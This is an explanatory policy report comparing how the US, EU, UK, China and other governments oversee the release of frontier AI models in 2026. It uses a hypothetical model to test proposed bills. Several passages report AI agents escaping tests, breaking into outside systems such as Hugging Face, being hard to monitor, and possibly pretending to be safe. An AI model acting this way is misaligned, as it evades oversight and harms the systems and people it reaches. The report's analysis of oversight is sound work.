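On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he had started calling "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they report directly to Trump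 and his chief of staff.

In mid-October, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or a failure to take responsibility for them. A case involving Anthropic prompted the warning. The company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems.

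Clayton was still only considering mandatory reporting, although the warning sounded like a regulator's and he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael would build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and that the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

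At that meeting the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for its work, and it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report's subjects are cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Adding biosecurity to the government's tests would close a gap in the June order, which covers only cyber abilities.

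On 3 December, the task force and the six companies set deadlines under the accord. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. There is no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release its next model long before the auditor reported.

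### Was this licensing under another name?

Of all these steps, only the export controls were clearly a legal command to a developer.

| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | What a developer could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements, May | Each company's consent | To take part |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | The president's general powers | To submit a model |
| Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 12 June | Export control powers | Nothing |
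| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None stated | The request, on paper |
| Unpublished framework, August | Executive Order 14409 | To submit a model |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None | To sign, or to keep its promises |
| Demand for incident reports, October | None stated | Unclear |
| Deadlines for auditors and standards, 3 December | None | To meet them |

The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the result "de facto licensing". It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can have it. It sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer, which OpenAI had noticed by the time officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

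The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, the administration secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back one company's model while a rival with ties to the president's family launches its own. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", so it is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic got equal treatment. But the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

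The Cato Institute, which usually wants far less regulation than the Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". It also opposes formal approval of the kind the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines, because such agencies can be slow and political. But a formal system would at least have to give technical reasons in public, let companies appeal and stay within limits set by Congress. Cato thinks the informal version is worse because it has the same dangers without these protections.

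Cato goes too far in concluding that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. By its own account, Anthropic had cooperated with officials on testing before the export controls, so the episode isn't evidence of what happens to a company that refuses. It does suggest that cooperating gives a company little protection, which may worry developers more.

The senators' letter is more cautious. The signed copy from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) is dated 3 August, the day before the companies saw the final framework. The senators don't call the system licensing, and they accept that officials may have been responding to real dangers. They object to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and ask the administration to explain within 30 days who makes these decisions, by what criteria, and how a company can challenge the evidence or appeal.

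The senators also asked about changes that officials tell a developer to make to its model, including informal demands under threat of export controls. The senators may have heard of such demands, but their question isn't evidence that officials made them. They worry too that unpredictable rules will push customers towards Chinese models. They note that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Mythos and Fable suspension, although other news could have contributed.

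The administration says, including in its June order, that it works with companies and does not license them. Clayton has said he wants the government to stay informed while "not holding people back". There is a good case for this description. Developers can still release a closed model without submitting it, and the framework does not cover open models. Commerce lifted its controls after 18 days, and OpenAI was able to launch broadly less than two weeks after its preview. If the danger in June was real, an agency that needed a year of hearings to write rules would have been too slow to help.

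The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about motives. Commerce's directive and OpenAI's statement that it limited its launch because the government asked are both on record, but nobody outside OpenAI knows why it agreed. It may have feared the same treatment as Anthropic, which the timing makes plausible. It may also have wanted to please an important customer, or have thought that officials had a point about the risk. Axios quotes an unnamed source saying that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". That suggests some pressure, but it describes companies that hope for favour more than they fear punishment.

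"De facto licensing" fits GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI held the model back at the government's request and launched it broadly after officials agreed. The term fits Mythos and Fable less well, because people were already using those models, so the export controls worked more like a product recall. It doesn't fit open-weight models at all.

The government can stop a closed model when it decides to, and developers now know this. This protects the public less than licensing would, because a dangerous model may reach users before any official has looked at it. It can also be harder on developers than licensing, because they cannot find out in advance what the government will accept.

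### Official involvement without public agreement

In June 2026, US government officials were involved in deciding when OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 to the public. If the only problem with self-regulation is that the developer is the sole judge, their involvement partly solved it. The officials also worked for an elected president, which gives them a better claim to speak for the public than OpenAI's managers have.

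But voters can only hold officials to account if they know roughly what the officials decided and why. The public never learned what risk officials saw in GPT-5.6, what changed between 26 June and 8 July, or how much risk remained when they cleared it. Anyone who thought the officials had been reckless or far too timid would have had nothing specific to object to.

The clearance of GPT-5.6 set no public standard for the next model, whereas Britain's decision on Canvey Island, though still political, led to a published criterion that applied to the next case. People could dispute that criterion, and companies could plan around it.

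The government could have kept its tests secret and still published its criteria, given a short reason for each restriction, and offered a way to appeal. These steps would have let people see how much risk the government had accepted on their behalf, though they would not by themselves have amounted to public agreement on how much to accept.

The Super Intelligence Force could involve the public more directly. Trump said that it would coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. The December meeting that set the deadlines for auditors was between officials and the six companies. The force's 120 days run out around 12 February 2027.

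## What positions have the EU, the UK, China and other governments taken?

In 2026 US officials intervened one model at a time, without a published standard. The European Union and China already had written rules, and Britain had an institute that tests models but can't stop a release. We can compare these governments by asking which risks they name, who judges whether a model is safe enough, whether anything binds the developer before release, and what happens if the developer breaks the rules.

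### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", mostly those above its compute threshold. A developer that offers such a model in the EU must test it, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. These duties have applied since August 2025.

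The Commission names more risks than most developers do. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must guard against cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation of people, fundamental rights violations, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, by comparison, has no category for manipulation.

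The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. The European Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to show developers how they could comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. The leaders of the safety chapter say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including developers, academics, campaign groups, national authorities and foreign observers. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and finished more than two months late.

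The Code was drafted much more openly than the American framework, which companies could read but not photograph. But the developers who would have to follow the Code helped to write it. Leaving them out would have been odd, because they know a lot about testing, but their role is a good reason to look closely at what the Code lets them decide.

Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the best-known Chinese developers have not signed.

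### What the Code asks before a release

A developer that follows the safety chapter starts by listing the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer describes how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

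The developer then compares the risk estimates with criteria it set in advance. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable. Under Commitment 4 of the text published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories decide "whether or not to proceed" based on this comparison. The Code calls this a "systemic risk acceptance determination", the phrase OpenAI uses in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. European rules therefore already treat accepting a risk as a separate decision from estimating it.

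But the developer chooses the criteria. They must be measurable and tied to what the model can do, and the developer must set them in advance so that it can't quietly relax them just before a launch. Two developers could still set different limits and both follow the Code. One might refuse to release a model that helps a novice with half the steps of making a pathogen, while the other might refuse only if the model helps with every step. The AI Office could argue that the second developer's criteria were too loose to satisfy the Act, but the Code contains no figure the Office could cite.

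Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless the developer can't find a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is about as safe as one that already complies. The second exception mostly helps developers updating their own models, because developers rarely know enough about a rival's model to make the comparison.

Finally, the developer must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for an answer. Developers have to publish a summary only if the model may be riskier than comparable models already available in the EU, and only as far as the summary helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's system card for Astra contains more than this rule would guarantee.

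The EU requires developers to do safety work and document it before releasing a model, but it doesn't require anyone else to agree with the result.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among these powers, but no rule requires one.

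A fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30bn could be fined up to €900m, compared with a maximum of $1m for a single violation of California's SB 53. For a developer with a turnover of €20m, the maximum is €15m, or three-quarters of its turnover.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials evaluating a model can demand its weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it. They can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. They can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity, which should help stop the company from learning the test questions. When they appoint outside experts, they must take into account any contracts those experts have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

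This partly answers Karpf's fear that evaluators inside AI companies would end up like Enron's auditors. The Commission can require access, while Amodei's embedded evaluators would have similar access at the company's invitation.

Article 5(3) contains the strongest power in the implementing act. In an urgent case, where there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

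That comes close to a power to block a release, and it resembles what the US Commerce Department did to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But a developer in Europe can read the legal test beforehand and challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Unlike a regulator in an approval system, the Commission must also find out about the danger and link it to a breach before it can act.

The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts can send the Commission an alert about a model if a simple majority of its members agrees. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert lets the Commission use its powers to request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures. The Commission decides the outcome.

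It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter to EU leaders, several organisations and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

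### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

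On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

The incidents were OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and three break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. On 6 November the AI Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem that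 OpenAI had disclosed in Astra.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she says that companies do report incidents but sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report is of limited use while a developer is unaware of an incident, as OpenAI was for a week in July.

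Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Up to then, no public record showed that it had used its new powers to impose a fine, a restriction or a compulsory evaluation. The Commission has moved more slowly than the Commerce Department, whose directive took two models offline within hours, but it has at least told the public which law it is using.

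The Commission may also have chosen a difficult first case, because the agents did their damage during testing and the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that escape a test, and Constantin reports that lawyers think it doesn't. However, a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

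The lawyers' reading of the exemption is simpler. The official's reading is also awkward because the same careless test could be legal or illegal depending on whose server an agent happened to reach. But under the lawyers' reading, European officials couldn't act on a model that was already breaking into European computers if its developer hadn't sold it yet. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this problem by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The courts may have to decide which reading is correct.

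### The UK's tests by agreement

Britain has focused on testing models rather than passing laws. In 2023, the government set up what is now UK AISI. The institute's first trends report, published in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The institute concentrates on severe dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, or that evade human control.

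UK AISI relies on developers to voluntarily give it access to unreleased models. If it finds a problem, it can tell the developer, which may fix it before launch. It can also warn ministers and publish research. It cannot demand access, delay a release or fine anyone. The institute said in its 2024 account of its approach to evaluations that it doesn't certify models as safe and that developers remain responsible for release decisions.

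For example, OpenAI launched Astra on schedule although UK AISI had not finished its tests. A regulator could have asked for another two weeks, but the institute could only say that its work was incomplete.

There is a good argument for keeping testing voluntary, because developers may be more willing to share early versions and explain their safeguards if a bad result can't block a launch. If it could, company lawyers would probably want to control everything the testers saw. The institute's access to so many systems suggests that the voluntary approach works well with companies that want to cooperate. But it can't make an unwilling company submit its model, which may be the one that most needs testing.

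In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out plans for new laws, the UK government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Its AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list a frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government has to consider the committee's report but doesn't have to follow it.

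### How registration became approval in China

China is the only government in this comparison that makes developers wait for officials before releasing a chatbot to the public, although the rules don't call this a licence. In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures require a provider to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement to ordinary public chatbots.

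Registration involves an official review, not just a notification. Local officials examine the provider's documents and try out the service before passing the case to the CAC. The provider is expected to wait until it is on the register before launching. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the authorities cleared the first group of services.

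The technical standard for these assessments came out in February 2024 and later became a national standard. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state and damaging the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

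The standard is unusually precise about what counts as a pass:

- The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- It keeps a second bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on.
- It keeps a third bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

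The last test stops a provider from passing the second one with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

These are numerical limits that a public authority chose in advance, which the frontier safety rules in Europe and America lack. But the limits apply to bad answers rather than catastrophes. A service may give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which might be tolerable for rude or biased replies but not for working instructions for a biological weapon. The 31 risks do not include the ability to break into computer systems.

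The measures also exclude organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not clearly cover a company that publishes weights for other developers to download, which is how many leading Chinese models are released. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can punish it under older laws on cybersecurity and data.

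The Chinese system shows that if governments have the power to approve releases, officials may use it against whatever they fear most. A state can check every chatbot before launch without giving the public any say in which risks it checks for.

### What Chinese documents say about severe risk

Chinese experts and officials write about catastrophic risks, mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2025, a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* under the CAC's guidance. The framework warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems.

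The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and revised it in July 2026. It works much like a Western developer's safety framework, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that a developer should not accept. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, and models that deceive people or copy themselves.

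The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published a report in November 2026 with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. The report recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with capability thresholds set in advance. The results could lead a developer to postpone deployment. The report also advises caution in work that might lead to superintelligence until developers have established "adequate safety and controllability".

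The report presents all this as scholarship rather than the position of any country. One co-lead, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, also chairs the EU's Scientific Panel, so the report's warnings unsurprisingly sound familiar to European readers. Having staff contribute to such a report does not commit a company to following it. When Stelling and colleagues looked for safety frameworks in 2025, they found none from Alibaba.

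China's binding pre-release checks concentrate on content. Its frontier-safety documents address severe risks, but they are advisory.

### South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the law closest to the EU's. Developers of models above its compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The ministry doesn't approve releases, but it can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The order matters much more than the fine for ignoring it, which is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a large laboratory. The government plans to impose no fines for at least the first year.

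In 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI, with no fines and no approval step. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and it can advise or guide the companies responsible. Ministries also publish *AI Guidelines for Business*, which they updated in March 2026. This approach may work well for Japanese companies that value good relations with officials, but it gives the government little power over foreign developers.

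In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to the public. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. Its November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

### Where governments agree and differ

| Government | Risks named | Who judges safety | Binding before release | After a breach |
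|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Weapons, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, rights | Developer; the Commission can check | Risk assessment and safeguards | Fines, restriction or recall |
| UK | Weapons, cyber, loss of control | Developer; UK AISI advises | No frontier-specific rule | No frontier-specific penalty |
| China | Political content, discrimination, rights; severe risks in guidance | Provider, then officials | Assessment and registration of public services | Correction, suspension, penalties under older laws |
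| South Korea | Safety risks of very large models | Developer, reporting to the ministry | Risk assessment and reduction | Orders, then small fines |
| Japan | Misuse and violations of rights | Developer | No frontier-specific rule | Investigation and advice |
| India | Misuse, bias and wider harm, in guidelines | Developer | No frontier-specific rule | Existing laws |

Governments agree most about which disasters to worry about. The EU's Code, the UK's tests and the Chinese frontier-safety documents all cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Because these governments agree on little else, this overlap is decent evidence that the dangers aren't just marketing by American labs. However, their experts read the same research and sometimes sit on the same panels, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

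These governments differ over who must be satisfied before a model is released. In every jurisdiction in the table, the developer makes the first judgment about severe risks, and usually the final one. Only the European Commission has both a clear duty to enforce and penalties large enough to worry a big laboratory, and it has not yet used them. Chinese officials decide whether a model can launch publicly, but they mainly assess other risks. None of these rules sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer must hold a model back.

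Many governments would also struggle to check a developer's answer. The World Internet Conference rated 24 countries using public evidence up to August 2026. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only 6 had them for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings involve judgment and can't capture secret work, so the exact shares deserve little weight. But the gap fits events in Europe in 2026, when the Commission had the legal power to recall a model but still had to ask two companies how many incidents there had been.

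## What power should a government have over a release?

A government can make developers report what they find, send in auditors, halt a dangerous model, require its approval for each release, or ban some models. American lawmakers have written a law or a bill for each of these. The most important difference between these powers is what happens when officials do nothing, perhaps because they are busy or can't agree. The release goes ahead if they only have the power to halt it, but not if the developer needs their approval.

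A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how the options differ. A large American laboratory plans to launch Heron on 1 March and run it on its own servers. In the laboratory's tests, Heron broke into a copy of a power company's control network in 2 of 20 attempts. When an outside security firm repeated the test, Heron failed in all 20 attempts. Nobody knows whether Heron could break into a real power company.

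These two results don't necessarily conflict. If Heron succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of no successes in 20 attempts is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The firm would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. So there is some evidence, but not proof, that Heron is dangerous.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger.

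Nobody could block Heron's launch under this law. If the launch violated the company's own framework, the state's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1m per violation, but only afterwards. A company that expects to earn $1bn from a release could easily afford such a fine, though the bad publicity might cost it more.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators in both states had wanted to go further. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the legislative analysis *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025). New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the RAISE Act's text with that of SB 53, according to Transformer's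 *We're in the dumbest timeline*.

The best argument for stopping at disclosure is that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer et al., 2026), calls this an evidence dilemma. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

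But Ziosi and her co-authors think California should go beyond SB 53. They want the state to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed a company's framework must be and which incident reports officials should look at first.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows why incident reporting rules need to be improved. It was one of the most informative incidents of the year, yet SB 53, a law meant to gather evidence, might not have required OpenAI to report it. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the intrusion hurt nobody. A separate category for models that deceive their developers might have covered the intrusion, but OpenAI could have argued that it didn't.

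### Compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 differs from the California and New York laws mainly by requiring independent third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. An auditor might discover that a company had hidden Heron's two successes, but an audit requirement alone doesn't let anyone block the launch.

The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require large developers to have an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verifier, which could see their unredacted records at any time.

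The verifier would judge a developer against a public standard. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". The bill therefore defines acceptable risk, which is rare in AI law, but the definition may be loose. Suppose Heron would bring $3bn of benefits a year and has a 1 in 200 yearly chance of causing a $500bn catastrophe. The expected damage is $2.5bn a year, so a verifier who compared only the two figures would pass it. Yet the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 25 times the limit that Britain's HSE sets for an industrial accident that kills 50 people. The comparison also ignores whether the people who benefit are the ones in danger.

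The developer would choose and pay its verifier. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, warns that verifiers could become rubber stamps for the industry. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, points out that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable.

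That threat works well against frequent failures, but catastrophes are rare. A lax verifier could pass unsafe models for years before one did visible harm, and its leniency would attract clients in the meantime. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. Having the government assign verifiers would probably help more, because developers couldn't then choose a lenient one.

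### Power to halt a model

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order works as follows:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
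3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

An order can restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so officials could act during testing, when the Hugging Face intrusion happened. A developer that disobeys faces fines of up to $10m per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

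If the verifier decided in February that Heron posed an imminent risk, the Secretary could stop the launch within days. But a verifier might not consider two successes in a laboratory test enough to call the risk "imminent", and the launch would then go ahead. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a release whether to block the model.

The July bill would also make these orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would discourage improvised measures like the June export controls, although officials could still justify such measures on other grounds. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Trahan's November revision as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

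The SAFE AI Act, another of the three, would give officials more information. Under the draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators could run the extra tests on Heron themselves rather than wait for a private verifier to report a problem.

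CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require it to keep people involved in the research. Hashim and colleagues believe that this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, so Heron's launch would depend on them.

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law, and only if that harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators paid by the laboratories would report such a risk to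 the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would need a court order to block the model.

Involving a judge would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. But the judge would have to find a serious, imminent danger in Heron's conflicting test results, possibly within a few days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He may well be right, but the government can already take a model offline without publishing its reasons, and some people would welcome a limit on that power.

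Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than his company's October draft. According to Common Dreams, it would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and that defying an emergency order could cost $20m a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that incident.

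### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the process and rely on independent verifiers for testing. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

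Heron couldn't launch on 1 March without that approval. The company would have to deal with the uncertainty by running more tests, strengthening its safeguards or waiting.

Sexton proposes a similar system, in which either CAISI or licensed verifiers would decide. He wants any block on a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. He would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, so power companies could use Heron to look for flaws in their own networks while the review continued.

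Other members of Congress have proposed parts of this. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote a 2025 bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that includes independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

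Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies as well as their models. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require an AI company worth at least $1bn to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. A company could therefore lose its right to operate for repeated carelessness, even if no single model was bad enough to block. But its future would also depend on a political vote.

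### Prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill, which he is working on with Representative Greg Casar, would also require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the government could break up a company that violated the law, and its executives could go to prison for decades.

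The best argument for a ban is that nobody knows how to control a system better than people at almost everything. A test might not reveal that such a system was pretending to be safe, and a mistake could be permanent. On this view, no evidence a developer could offer today would justify approving such a system.

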